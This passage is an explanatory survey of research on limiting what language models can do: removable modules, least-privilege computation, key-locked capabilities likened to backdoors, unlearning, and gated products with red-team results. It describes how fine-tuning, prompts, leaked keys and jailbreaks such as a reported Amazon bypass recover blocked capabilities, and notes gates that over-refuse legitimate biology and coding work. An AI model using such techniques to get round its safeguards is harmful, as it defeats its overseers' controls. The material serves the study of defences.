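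The researchers gave the models a story opening in which a boy named Samuel hears a strange whirring outside before dawn. GRAM continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The ratios depended on how much of the sensitive text the core learned from. They were 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed topics when the core never learned from the four special topics, and 1.04 and 0.89 when it always did. In another test, as the number of modules rose from four to 20, the ratio stayed near 0.9 for kept topics and rose slightly for removed topics, within a range of 0.65 to 0.74.

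The second experiment used real text and a model with 800 million weights. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four sensitive categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented specialised or proprietary code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that a model couldn't do better on virology just by learning how papers are formatted.

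GRAM and LoRA performed about as well as filtering did on general text, kept categories and removed categories. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five profiles, whereas GRAM and LoRA each used the compute of one run. MaxEnt again seemed to work until malicious fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

That fine-tuning attack was modest, using about half a million tokens per category, although Roland and colleagues chose the stage of training at which the attacker did best. The attack on filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues expect a better-resourced attacker to recover some of the capability, as would also happen with a filtered model.

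In the third experiment, they trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training data in proportion. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. On removed categories, larger models fell further behind a baseline of the same size, and malicious fine-tuning recovered less of the lost performance.

This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models with their modules removed are still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than smaller ones. Part of the greater resistance comes from the design of the test, because the attacker's half a million tokens became a smaller share of the training data as models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's virology score with the module on jumped above the trend, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

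### Combining modules and coping with missing labels

LoRA did so well in these experiments that a developer might reasonably prefer it. The researchers also built each method's removable parts in the other's style and found that this made little difference. How they trained the parts mattered more. The case for GRAM therefore depends mainly on two situations in which it did better.

A model may need to serve several sensitive capabilities together. Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one training run. Roland and colleagues compared a model with only the virology module on against the same model with all four on. GRAM predicted virology equally well in both cases, although it had never trained with all four on. Switching on all four LoRA adapters, by contrast, made the model worse in every category. These results are good evidence that GRAM works with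 one module on or with all four, and somewhat weaker evidence that it works with other combinations.

The other situation is incomplete labelling. Real training data is too large for anyone to label perfectly, and a filter can't remove text it fails to identify. The researchers therefore removed half the labels from the training data of a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, so the core learned from any virology in it. GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabelled text and let both the core and the modules learn from it.

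| Compute ratio with half the labels missing | General text | Removed categories |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 or below | 0.85 |

GRAM removed much more than filtering did, with a small loss of performance on general text. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains this, as in the earlier work, but haven't confirmed it. They also had to shrink the modules to make GRAM work well here. The missing labels were random, whereas a real filter tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous passage inside an otherwise ordinary article. It is not yet known whether GRAM would handle those errors equally well.

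### What GRAM has not yet had to do

All these models only predict text, and none has had instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow a system prompt. Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training would preserve the separation between modules. A support chatbot needs it, so the results don't yet show that a provider could sell the shop a working chatbot with virology switched off.

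The compute ratio also measures how well a model predicts text. This usually tracks practical ability, but a model might predict cybersecurity papers poorly and still help with a simple attack. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Adding modules to a large training system would take a lot of engineering.

Data filtering is vulnerable to prompts that supply the missing information. Shilov and colleagues expect selective masking to have the same weakness, and GRAM has no obvious protection against such prompts either.

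### Least-privilege language models

GRAM requires training a model from scratch. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that is already trained and limits how much of its internal computation each request can use. It treats that amount as a privilege, like access rights on a computer, and divides the system into three parts.

1. The monitor collects signals about a request, such as its wording, the user's role or how uncertain the model is.
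2. The allocator uses those signals to choose a privilege level, g.
3. The enforcer runs the model with only the computation that level g permits.

The enforcer relies on a property of matrices. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying vectors by large tables of weights. Any such table, W, can be written as a sum of simple parts, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. Mathematicians call these rank-one parts. At privilege g, the enforcer uses only the first g of them:

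W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g,

where each b is a column and each a is a row. Raising g adds parts without changing the earlier ones, and the highest setting restores full privilege.

A table with two rows and two columns shows the effect. Let b₁ = (1, 1) and a₁ = (2, 2), and let b₂ = (1, −1) and a₂ = (1, −1). Then

- W(1) has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)
- W(2) has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3)

At full privilege, the input (1, 0) produces (3, 1), and the input (0, 1) produces (1, 3). At g = 1, both inputs produce (2, 2), so a later calculation that uses only this output cannot determine which input produced it. In a real model, the same information may also reach later layers by other routes, so limiting one layer may not remove a capability.

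Simply cutting parts from a finished model makes it fail badly, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the model at both full privilege and a randomly chosen lower level in every training step. Performance then declines gradually as the privilege level g falls.

They tested the method on small models, including Pythia-1B (about a billion weights) and Qwen2.5-0.5B (about half a billion). One task was to decide whether a string of letters contained a shorter string. The table gives accuracy and the average number of rank-one parts used, averaged over three target accuracies.

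| Rule for choosing g | Pythia-1B accuracy | Pythia-1B parts used | Qwen2.5-0.5B accuracy | Qwen2.5-0.5B parts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest | 100% | 2,048 | 100% | 896 |
| Always the lowest | 76% | 128 | 78% | 56 |
| One fixed level that meets the target | 92% | 597 | 93% | 299 |
| Start low and rise step by step if unsure | 89% | 291 | 90% | 178 |
| Start low and jump to the highest if unsure | 90% | 859 | 90% | 353 |

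Raising the privilege level step by step used much less privilege than keeping it fixed, but it was slightly less accurate and needed several passes through the model on difficult questions. At low privilege, the model usually still answered easy questions correctly, while its accuracy fell most on hard ones.

However, raising privilege when the model is unsure is a bad security rule, because a difficult request for malicious code would get access to more of the model's capabilities than an easy question about a parcel. Rauba and colleagues' framework allows the allocator to consider a user's role or cap privilege, but in their experiments it used only the request. An allocator that tries to detect dangerous requests would face the same problem as a classifier gate, since attackers can disguise what they want.

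The experiment closest to the shop's needs tried to suppress whole subjects. The researchers searched Qwen2.5-0.5B for places where cuts would lower scores on chemistry questions but not on other subjects. Cutting in only a few places suppressed chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, with little effect on the remaining subjects. This is promising, but an attacker might still be able to extract the knowledge from a model that scores lower on an exam.

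Rauba and colleagues checked whether low privilege removes an ability or only hides it. They trained Pythia-1B to judge whether brackets were balanced, then instructed it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. With 512 or more parts, the accuracy of its written answers fell to about chance, but a simple classifier could still read the correct judgement from its activations. With 64 or fewer, the classifier's accuracy also fell to about chance, so the activations no longer held the answer in a form the classifier could read.

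That supports their claim that low privilege does more than a refusal. But the evidence comes from a single artificial task, and the model had also become bad at that task when asked normally. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that repeated prompting can't recover a suppressed capability unless the privilege level rises. In their impact statement, they say more cautiously that adaptive prompts or fine-tuning may recover one. The cautious version is the one to rely on, because none of their experiments used either method to attack a suppressed subject.

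### Capabilities locked with a key

Another approach ties a capability to a *credential*, such as a secret password that the provider gives only to approved users. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to recognise a key made of ten random tokens, which an approved user puts in the system prompt. For medical questions, training rewards a detailed answer when the key is present and a refusal when it is absent. Other questions get a normal answer either way.

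The key works like a deliberate backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Its ten random tokens are hard to guess, but the medical knowledge stays in the weights even when the key is absent. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker who can fine-tune such a model doesn't need the key. They cite work by Greenblatt and others in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples restored capabilities locked with a password.

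A leaked key is worse because the model can't tell an approved doctor from a stranger who has copied the doctor's key, so anyone with the key gets the same access. *Locket* (2025), which proposes a way to lock paid features in a model, therefore lists guessing and sharing credentials among the attacks that a good design must withstand. A provider can cancel an ordinary API key by deleting it from a database, but a key the model has learned stays valid until someone retrains the model or blocks the key before it reaches the model.

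The provider could keep the key on its own server and insert it into a hidden prompt only for approved accounts. Users would have no key to leak directly, but the protection would depend on the server's account check, much as it would if the model had no trained key. The key could also leak through the model's answers. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) shows that secrets in a prompt can leave detectable traces in answers on unrelated topics.

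El Feghali and colleagues use a key that is applied to the model's weights rather than included in the prompt. Their *tiered language model* has two arrangements of the same weights: a public one that works like an ordinary model, and one with additional abilities. The key is a list of swaps that produces the second arrangement by exchanging certain neurons and attention heads (parts that combine information from different tokens) between layers. The swaps affect about 5% of the weights.

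The developer first trains both arrangements on public data from scratch, so that each works as a language model. The public arrangement learns to depend less on the 5% of weights that will later move. The developer then freezes the other 95% and trains the movable weights on private data with the swaps in place, while penalising any change in the public arrangement's behaviour.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights this way. The larger model learned Spanish from four billion tokens in its keyed arrangement, with no improvement in its public arrangement. The smaller model memorised facts from 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. The overhead of the first training stage can be as low as about 5%.

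This is an improvement on a password in the prompt, because nobody can apply the swaps by typing. El Feghali and colleagues also report that the models resist attempts to extract private abilities through fine-tuning or with part of the key. But if the whole key leaks after the developer has released the weights, everyone who downloaded them can unlock the capability permanently, because the developer can't change the key in those copies.

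### Who holds the switch

These designs differ most in who decides when a capability is available and in whether switching it off leaves anything for an attacker to find.

| Design | Who decides | What is absent when the capability is off | What an attacker could restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking or GRAM, with the module deleted before release | The developer, before anyone receives the model | The module's weights, though the core may keep some related knowledge | Part or all of the capability, with enough fine-tuning or information in the prompt |
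| GRAM on a provider's server | The provider, for each deployment | The module, but only from the calculation | The full capability, by stealing the module or an account that can use it |
| Least-privilege model | The allocator, for each request | Some parts of the weight tables, but only from the calculation | The full capability, by controlling g; possibly some of it through prompts or fine-tuning |
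| SudoLM | Anyone who has the key | Nothing | The full capability, with the key; possibly also by fine-tuning without it |
| Tiered language model | Anyone who has the key and the weights | Nothing from the file, although the public arrangement doesn't display the capability | The full capability, with the key; small models resisted fine-tuning without it |

If the provider fixes the shop's profile in advance, an attacker's message can't influence the decision that a support chatbot doesn't need virology. A least-privilege allocator is more flexible, but it reads the message and may make the wrong choice. The fixed profile also needs no secret that a customer could pass on. However, it protects only against misuse of the missing knowledge, not against an injected email that tells the shop's agent to issue a refund.

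With GRAM, the developer has to choose the categories before training starts. If a dangerous capability without its own module turns up later, GRAM has no way to switch it off. Rauba and colleagues' method can at least search a finished model for parts to cut, and a developer who uses LoRA can add an adapter later for a capability that the core never learned.

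## Whether one capability can be separated from the rest

Filtering, unlearning and GRAM all depend on a developer being able to remove one capability from a model while leaving the others working. The evidence from language models on whether this is possible is mixed. One mathematical result on least privilege in machine learning concerns a different problem, so it does not rule this out, although it appears to.

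### The least-privilege learning theorem

Suppose a phone app judges whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The phone converts the photograph, X, into a list of numbers, Z, and sends only Z to a company's server, which uses it to predict the label, Y ("smiling" or "not smiling"). The user wants Z to help with this prediction without revealing anything else, such as the person's race. Several researchers had proposed training systems to produce such a Z, an approach called least-privilege learning. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) gave the first exact definition of the idea and proved a limit on it.

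The theorem compares two quantities.

usefulness = log₂ (chance of guessing Y from Z ÷ chance of guessing Y without Z)

leakage = the highest value, over every attribute S, of log₂ (chance of guessing S from Z and Y ÷ chance of guessing S from Y alone)

The attribute S can be anything about the photograph or its label. The answer, Y, appears in both halves of the leakage formula because anyone who uses the service has to reveal it and whatever can be inferred from it. In one collection of face photographs, the label "attractive" was correlated with perceived gender, so revealing that label alone would reveal a little about gender. The formula doesn't count that information as leakage from the representation.

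Stadler and colleagues assume that every label has at least a small probability for every possible input. This is reasonable for smiles, since two people may label the same face differently. Under this assumption, leakage can never be lower than usefulness.

If half the people in the photographs are smiling, a guess without Z is right 50% of the time. If Z raises this to 90%, its usefulness is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = log₂(1.8), or about 0.85 bits. The company must then be able to guess some other attribute correctly at least about 1.8 times as often as it could from the label alone. This holds for any training method or network design, because the two-step proof uses only the probabilities.

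1. Any photograph could have either label, so knowing the label doesn't rule out any photograph. In the worst case, Z therefore leaks as much to a company that knows the label as to one that doesn't.
2. The phone computes Z from the photograph alone, so Z carries information about the label only through what it reveals about the photograph. The worst-case leakage about the photograph is therefore at least as large as the usefulness.

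The limit disappears when the label is a fixed function of the input, such as whether the photograph is wider than it is tall. The phone can compute the label and send only that, which gives full usefulness and zero leakage. With smiles, the phone can send only its best guess. If the guess is wrong, a company that also knows the true label learns that smiles are hard to judge on this face.

The guarantee concerns a ratio, so it may sound stronger than it is. For an attribute with a thousand equally likely values, raising the chance of a correct guess from 0.1% to 0.18% counts as a 1.8-fold gain. The attribute also need not matter to anyone. Mathematically, the most revealing attribute is something like a serial number for the exact photograph.

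Stadler and colleagues therefore ran experiments with ordinary attributes. They trained networks on about 8,400 face photographs to predict one of 12 attributes, then tried to infer the others from each network's internal representation of the photographs. For every task, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the representation's usefulness for that task. They then trained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but the leakage of another then exceeded the representation's usefulness, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

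The theorem covers what a shared representation reveals about its input, so it is relevant to the suggestion by He and colleagues that a voice product might strip out the features that identify a speaker and keep the rest. It may still be possible to hide one chosen attribute, but it is impossible to hide everything except an uncertain label.

The theorem defines "privilege" as the ability to infer something about an input, whereas the shop worries about what its chatbot can produce. Someone might be able to tell from a chatbot's activations that a customer had asked about chemistry, even if the model had no knowledge of chemistry. The theorem therefore does not cover whether a developer can make a generative model unable to do a task. Its formulas do not describe what a model's weights contain or how fast it can relearn a skill. The theorem may suggest by analogy that useful systems carry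 more than their task needs, but it does not prove that capabilities are inseparable.

### Why skills overlap inside a network

Michaud and colleagues describe two ways a general model might work and leave open which is correct. If the model has learned many separate mechanisms, one for each kind of task, an engineer could in principle copy the needed ones into a narrow model. If its intelligence instead comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow model as strong as the general one could be hard to build.

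An experiment with toy networks shows why separation is hard even when the tasks are distinct. Each simple task was to say whether a group of four binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The complex task was to do the same for all 16 digits in four groups. A network that has learned the simple tasks can combine their four answers, but one trained only on complex examples has to find a pattern across all 16 digits at once, which would explain why no network trained that way learned the task. A developer who removed the simple tasks from training as unnecessary would have lost the complex one as well.

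Skills can also share parts without depending on each other. According to a common hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so many features must share neurons. But the amount of overlap in these toy networks varied with their random starting weights. In some, the two skills were separate enough for pruning to remove the unwanted one permanently. Overlap is common but not inevitable, at least in networks this small.

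### What a model learns without being taught

A more direct way to measure dependence is to withhold the training for one skill and see how much of that skill the model learns anyway. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did this with chess games, molecular formulas, web text and other material.

In chess, a player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must deal with the attack, so many ordinary moves become illegal. Marosi and Antal gave chess models whole games as input but did not train them to predict the replies to check. A model with 64 million weights gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model, so it had clearly not learned the rule. Yet the legal reply it ranked highest matched the move actually played 64% of the time, compared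 with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance.

The games this model read in training still included other players' replies to check, so Marosi and Antal trained further models only on games without any checks. At their first check, these models ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for normal models. They had learned most of what they needed to choose between legal replies from positions without check.

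When the researchers restored the missing training, the models caught up quickly. The last column compares the amount of data they needed with the amount a new model of the same size needs to reach the same level.

| What was missing | Model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to check | Several sizes of chess model | 0.1–0.8%, or 3–7.5% including a warm-up without the missing data |
| Capitals of countries | Two web-text models with 7 billion weights | 1.1% and 1.8% from the last checkpoint |
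| 97% of documents about the programming language Rust | A web-text model with 7 billion weights | 2.1% to close half the gap in predicting Rust terms |

Marosi and Antal tested whether trained networks simply learn anything faster than new ones. They scrambled the chess moves to create a false rule, which new models learned about as fast as the true one. Trained models that had missed the true rule needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the false rule as the true one. The final checkpoint of one web-text model needed 12 times as much data to learn a false list of capitals as the true list. Most of the trained models' head start was therefore specific to the missing skill.

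For chess, a simple formula predicts how far behind a model will be. Let f be the share of the skill's examples used in training. At the same level of general progress,

odds(f) = f × odds(all examples) + (1 − f) × odds(no examples),

where the odds are those of choosing a legal escape from check over a move that leaves the king exposed. Marosi and Antal write τ for the support that the rest of the data gives, relative to what the skill's own examples add. A model with no examples then has τ ÷ (1 + τ) of the normal model's odds. As the chess models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.014, so this share fell from 13% to 1.4%.

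Withholding examples therefore looks more effective as models improve, because the gap in performance widens. But relearning also takes less data. For each unit that general progress raised a normal model's log odds above the target level, the data needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold in molecular formulas. Rathi and Radford had seen both trends in their medical filtering experiments.

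A low test score is poor evidence that a model would need a lot of training to learn a skill. One model of molecular formulas gave the symbol that closes a ring of atoms a probability of 0.04%. Two training steps after the missing examples were put back into its training data, the probability was 36%. Among models that scored near the bottom, the score correctly predicted which of two would relearn with less training only 53% of the time, little better than chance.

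These results seem to conflict with the durability of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, but the attack on those models used far less training relative to their pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues used data equal to about 0.055% of the model's pretraining data. Marosi and Antal trained the Rust model further, by up to 13% of its pretraining. After the most training, 37% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, up from 18%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. An attacker who can afford that much training on a large model probably has other options.

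Some of the chess evidence suggests that capabilities can be separated, even when they are parts of one simple rule. Training one small model on replies to attacks by a knight, which a player can't block, raised the probability it gave to legal replies in such positions from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. Removing examples from closely related positions also reduced the rest of the data's support for the skill by 63%. A developer can therefore weaken a skill further by filtering out related examples, but the model then loses whatever else those examples teach.

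### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain a model to restore knowledge that was removed from it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that a capable model can use that knowledge once someone describes it in the prompt.

One example is a model that knows three animals by their features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. If the developer removes every trace of tigers, a user can still describe a big, striped cat under another name, and the model can reason about it as before. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

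Better unlearning doesn't help, because even a perfect method can only produce the model that training without tigers would have produced. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues later confirmed the simplest version of it, in which the prompt contains the missing facts.

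A harder case is when the model has to use a few hints to work out what is missing. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested this in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, so it should know nothing of digital computers. They then gave talkie and smaller models of the same kind some example Python functions and 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems.

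The pre-1931 models solved a few of the programming problems. In one case, the prompt included a function that shifts each letter forward by five places, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift. All the correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. Models trained on the modern web did far better, though the pre-1931 models improved slowly and steadily with size. At talkie's size, a user gets little that the examples did not already contain. The leading models reason much better than talkie, so this result is weak evidence of how much they could reconstruct from examples.

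Roland and colleagues reply that removal is still worthwhile. On a closed model, the developer can monitor the prompt and flag dangerous material before the model answers. Rebuilding a subject this way might also require feeding the model millions of tokens, which uses computing time on every attempt. Both points are fair, but the developer can't monitor an open model that an attacker runs privately. Even on a closed model, a description that builds a forbidden idea out of harmless parts, like the big, striped cat, is much harder to flag than material that looks dangerous.

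### Facts, specialised skills and general reasoning

The case for separation is strongest for facts and specialised subjects. Filtering and GRAM removed such knowledge with little loss of other capabilities. Talkie lacks most knowledge of the past century, but it performed about as well on language understanding and numeracy as an otherwise identical model trained on modern web text. It scored lower on knowledge tests, though excluding questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain part of the remaining gap.

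A model can also keep knowledge from different sources apart. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) compares a design that does this with a standard model of the same size. The new design averaged 56.0% on four general tests, and the standard model averaged 55.5%. They recalled facts from individual Wikipedia articles equally well. But both models are weak. On Winogrande, where guessing would score about 50%, they scored 53% and 51%, so that test could hardly have detected a loss of reasoning ability.

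Reasoning skills are harder to isolate because they apply far beyond the examples a model learned them from. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", calls such skills derived capabilities. A model might learn to reason in careful steps from one set of worked solutions and then reason that way on all kinds of problems. Stopping it from repeating those solutions would not stop it from reasoning in steps.

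In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model, because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A developer could hardly leave all of that training out of a model it sells to programmers.

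Anthropic tried to separate the two in its next release, Claude Opus 4.7. According to ITPro, the company said that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at security work but also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show that the efforts worked. Anthropic also added safeguards to block dangerous requests, which suggests that it did not rely on the training alone.

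The distinction between facts and skills is only a rough guide to which capabilities can be separated from the rest. Capitals are facts, but Marosi and Antal's models relearned them with little retraining, probably because ordinary text links Paris to France in many ways that the researchers did not mask. The amount of other training data that bears on a capability seems to matter more. Little other data bears on a laboratory procedure described in a few specialised papers, but a great deal bears on programming. The shop's chatbot uses something close to programming whenever it writes a structured request to look up an order.

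### Listing what to forbid or what to allow

A *block-list* names what a model must not do, and an *allow-list* names what it may do and forbids the rest. Nobody can write down everything a model can do, and a block-list leaves the unknown abilities on while an allow-list turns them off. With a complete list of abilities, the choice would hardly matter, since either list would determine the other.

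Mythos Preview supports Hernandez's case for allow-lists, because a block-list based on the tasks the model was trained on would have left out security. Shumailov and colleagues add that even experts find it hard to predict what a model can infer by combining harmless pieces of knowledge.

That last difficulty affects allow-lists too. A list that permits "big", "striped" and "cat" also permits tigers without naming them. When an allow-list is applied to training data, the permitted task may also need skills that nobody thought to list, as the parity networks illustrate. A support chatbot that handles only deliveries, returns and warranties still needs arithmetic to split a refund and some geography to explain a delay.

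An allow-list that is too narrow is also easier to notice than a block-list that is too narrow, because customers get refusals and complain. Suppose 100 of the shop's 5,000 daily messages are reasonable but fall outside its allow-list. If staff read the refused messages and find that five missing topics account for 80 of them, adding those topics cuts the wrongly refused messages to 20. When a block-list is too narrow, the requests it misses are not refused, so the first sign of trouble may be an attack.

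Refusals under a block-list can also help an attacker. Shumailov and colleagues point out that when a model rejects a particular chemical recipe, a malicious user can learn which recipes are worth pursuing. A chatbot with an allow-list reveals less, because it uses the same words to refuse harmless requests outside its list, such as one for a soup recipe.

An allow-list is the better choice for the shop wherever it can list every permitted item, such as input channels, tools and the people an agent may email. The shop can also use one for topics, provided that customers whose requests fall outside the list can reach a member of staff. The developer of the underlying model sells it to thousands of businesses and can't list everything they might legitimately need, so in training it has to use a block-list of a few severe subjects instead. It then has to keep testing for skills that nobody planned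 and add them to the block-list.

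## Giving sensitive capabilities only to verified users

Some customers need the subjects that a developer would put on a block-list. Programmers who maintain an operating system can use a model that finds flaws in it, and researchers working on gene therapies can use one that predicts how a virus's shell assembles, though the shop has no use for either. A developer can block this work by default and unlock it only for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This applies access scoping to people and doesn't require a second model.

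A company testing its own server and a criminal attacking it may type the same question, so the request alone often doesn't show who should get an answer. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), this is why Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, whoever asks.

### One model sold as two products

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic expected similar skills to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix as much as they could first. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding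 Project Glasswing* (2026).

This approach also prevented everyone else from using the model's ordinary writing and programming skills. On 9 June, Anthropic therefore released one underlying model as two products. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners.

Fable's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which here means collecting answers to train a rival model. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones, so that each group gets only the exception its work requires.

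Fable's weights still contain all these skills. Removable modules might one day keep the skills out of the model's computation, but for now the split is only as strong as the gates and other safeguards around the model.

### The safety margin

A gate can't perfectly separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so Anthropic sets its gates to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the *safety margin*.

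Suppose a gate scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and harmful ones score 60 or more. With the threshold at 60, a trick that lowers a request's score by 10 points gets a harmful request scoring 65 past the gate. With the threshold at 30, the same trick works only on requests that scored below 40, none of which is harmful. But the lower threshold also blocks every honest request that scores between 30 and 60.

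Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the gate would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic gave Fable a much larger margin than any earlier model. At first, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, knowing this would frustrate legitimate researchers.

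In Anthropic's early data, the gates sent requests to the weaker model in less than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a false refusal must be lower. But the figure is an average over all users. If 2% of sessions came from biologists and the gates intervened in every one, Fable would be useless for biology even though the overall figure could still be well below 5%.

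### Tests before release

Anthropic reported all of the following results when it launched Fable, though outsiders carried out some of the tests.

| Test of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the gates | No progress on any task |
| Single harmful requests from an outside partner, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable complied with none |
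| Bug bounty open to outsiders, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Long tasks attempted by outside red teams | No universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one |
| Automated attacker with 400 turns, mostly on simple tasks | More resistant than Anthropic's earlier general models |

The bug bounty and the red-team tests are the most informative because people could adapt their attacks. The institute had only a brief time to test, so its partial success suggests that a determined team with more time might have succeeded fully. The first test also used a setting that blocks flagged requests outright, so it doesn't measure how much help an attacker would get from Opus 4.8, which answers those requests in the ordinary product.

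### The Amazon bypass and the export controls

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the release. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

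On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open model. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker gained nothing from Fable that other models couldn't provide. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that its gates blocked only because of the safety margin.

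The government's reasoning is harder to assess. According to Anthropic's account in eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, the order cited national security but gave no specifics. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had added to their concern. A government might reasonably fear that others would follow a bypass found so early, even if the first one did little harm.

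Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about this bypass but weaker evidence about what other bypasses might unlock. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. The government's remedy fitted the problem poorly, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American citizen. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls. Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

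Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new gate that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is for one known technique and doesn't cover attacks adapted to the new gate. Even if only 1% of attempts got through, a persistent attacker would probably get an answer eventually, although Anthropic expects such answers to lack the detail an attacker needs. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

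The new gate flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. By Anthropic's own account, the gate made programmers' work harder in order to block something that weaker models already do. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced the Amazon results, though it has its own cyber safeguards.

Part of the dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone withdraws a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft asks four questions:

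- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models?
- For how many different attack tasks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first question. An agreed scale would be more useful if someone other than the model's developer did the scoring.

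### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic still sells one model as two products, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes Fable as the version with strong cyber and biology safeguards. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program or a Cyber Verification Program.

The cyber programme took its present form on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with an earlier scheme that had relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. The rules below come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

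| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
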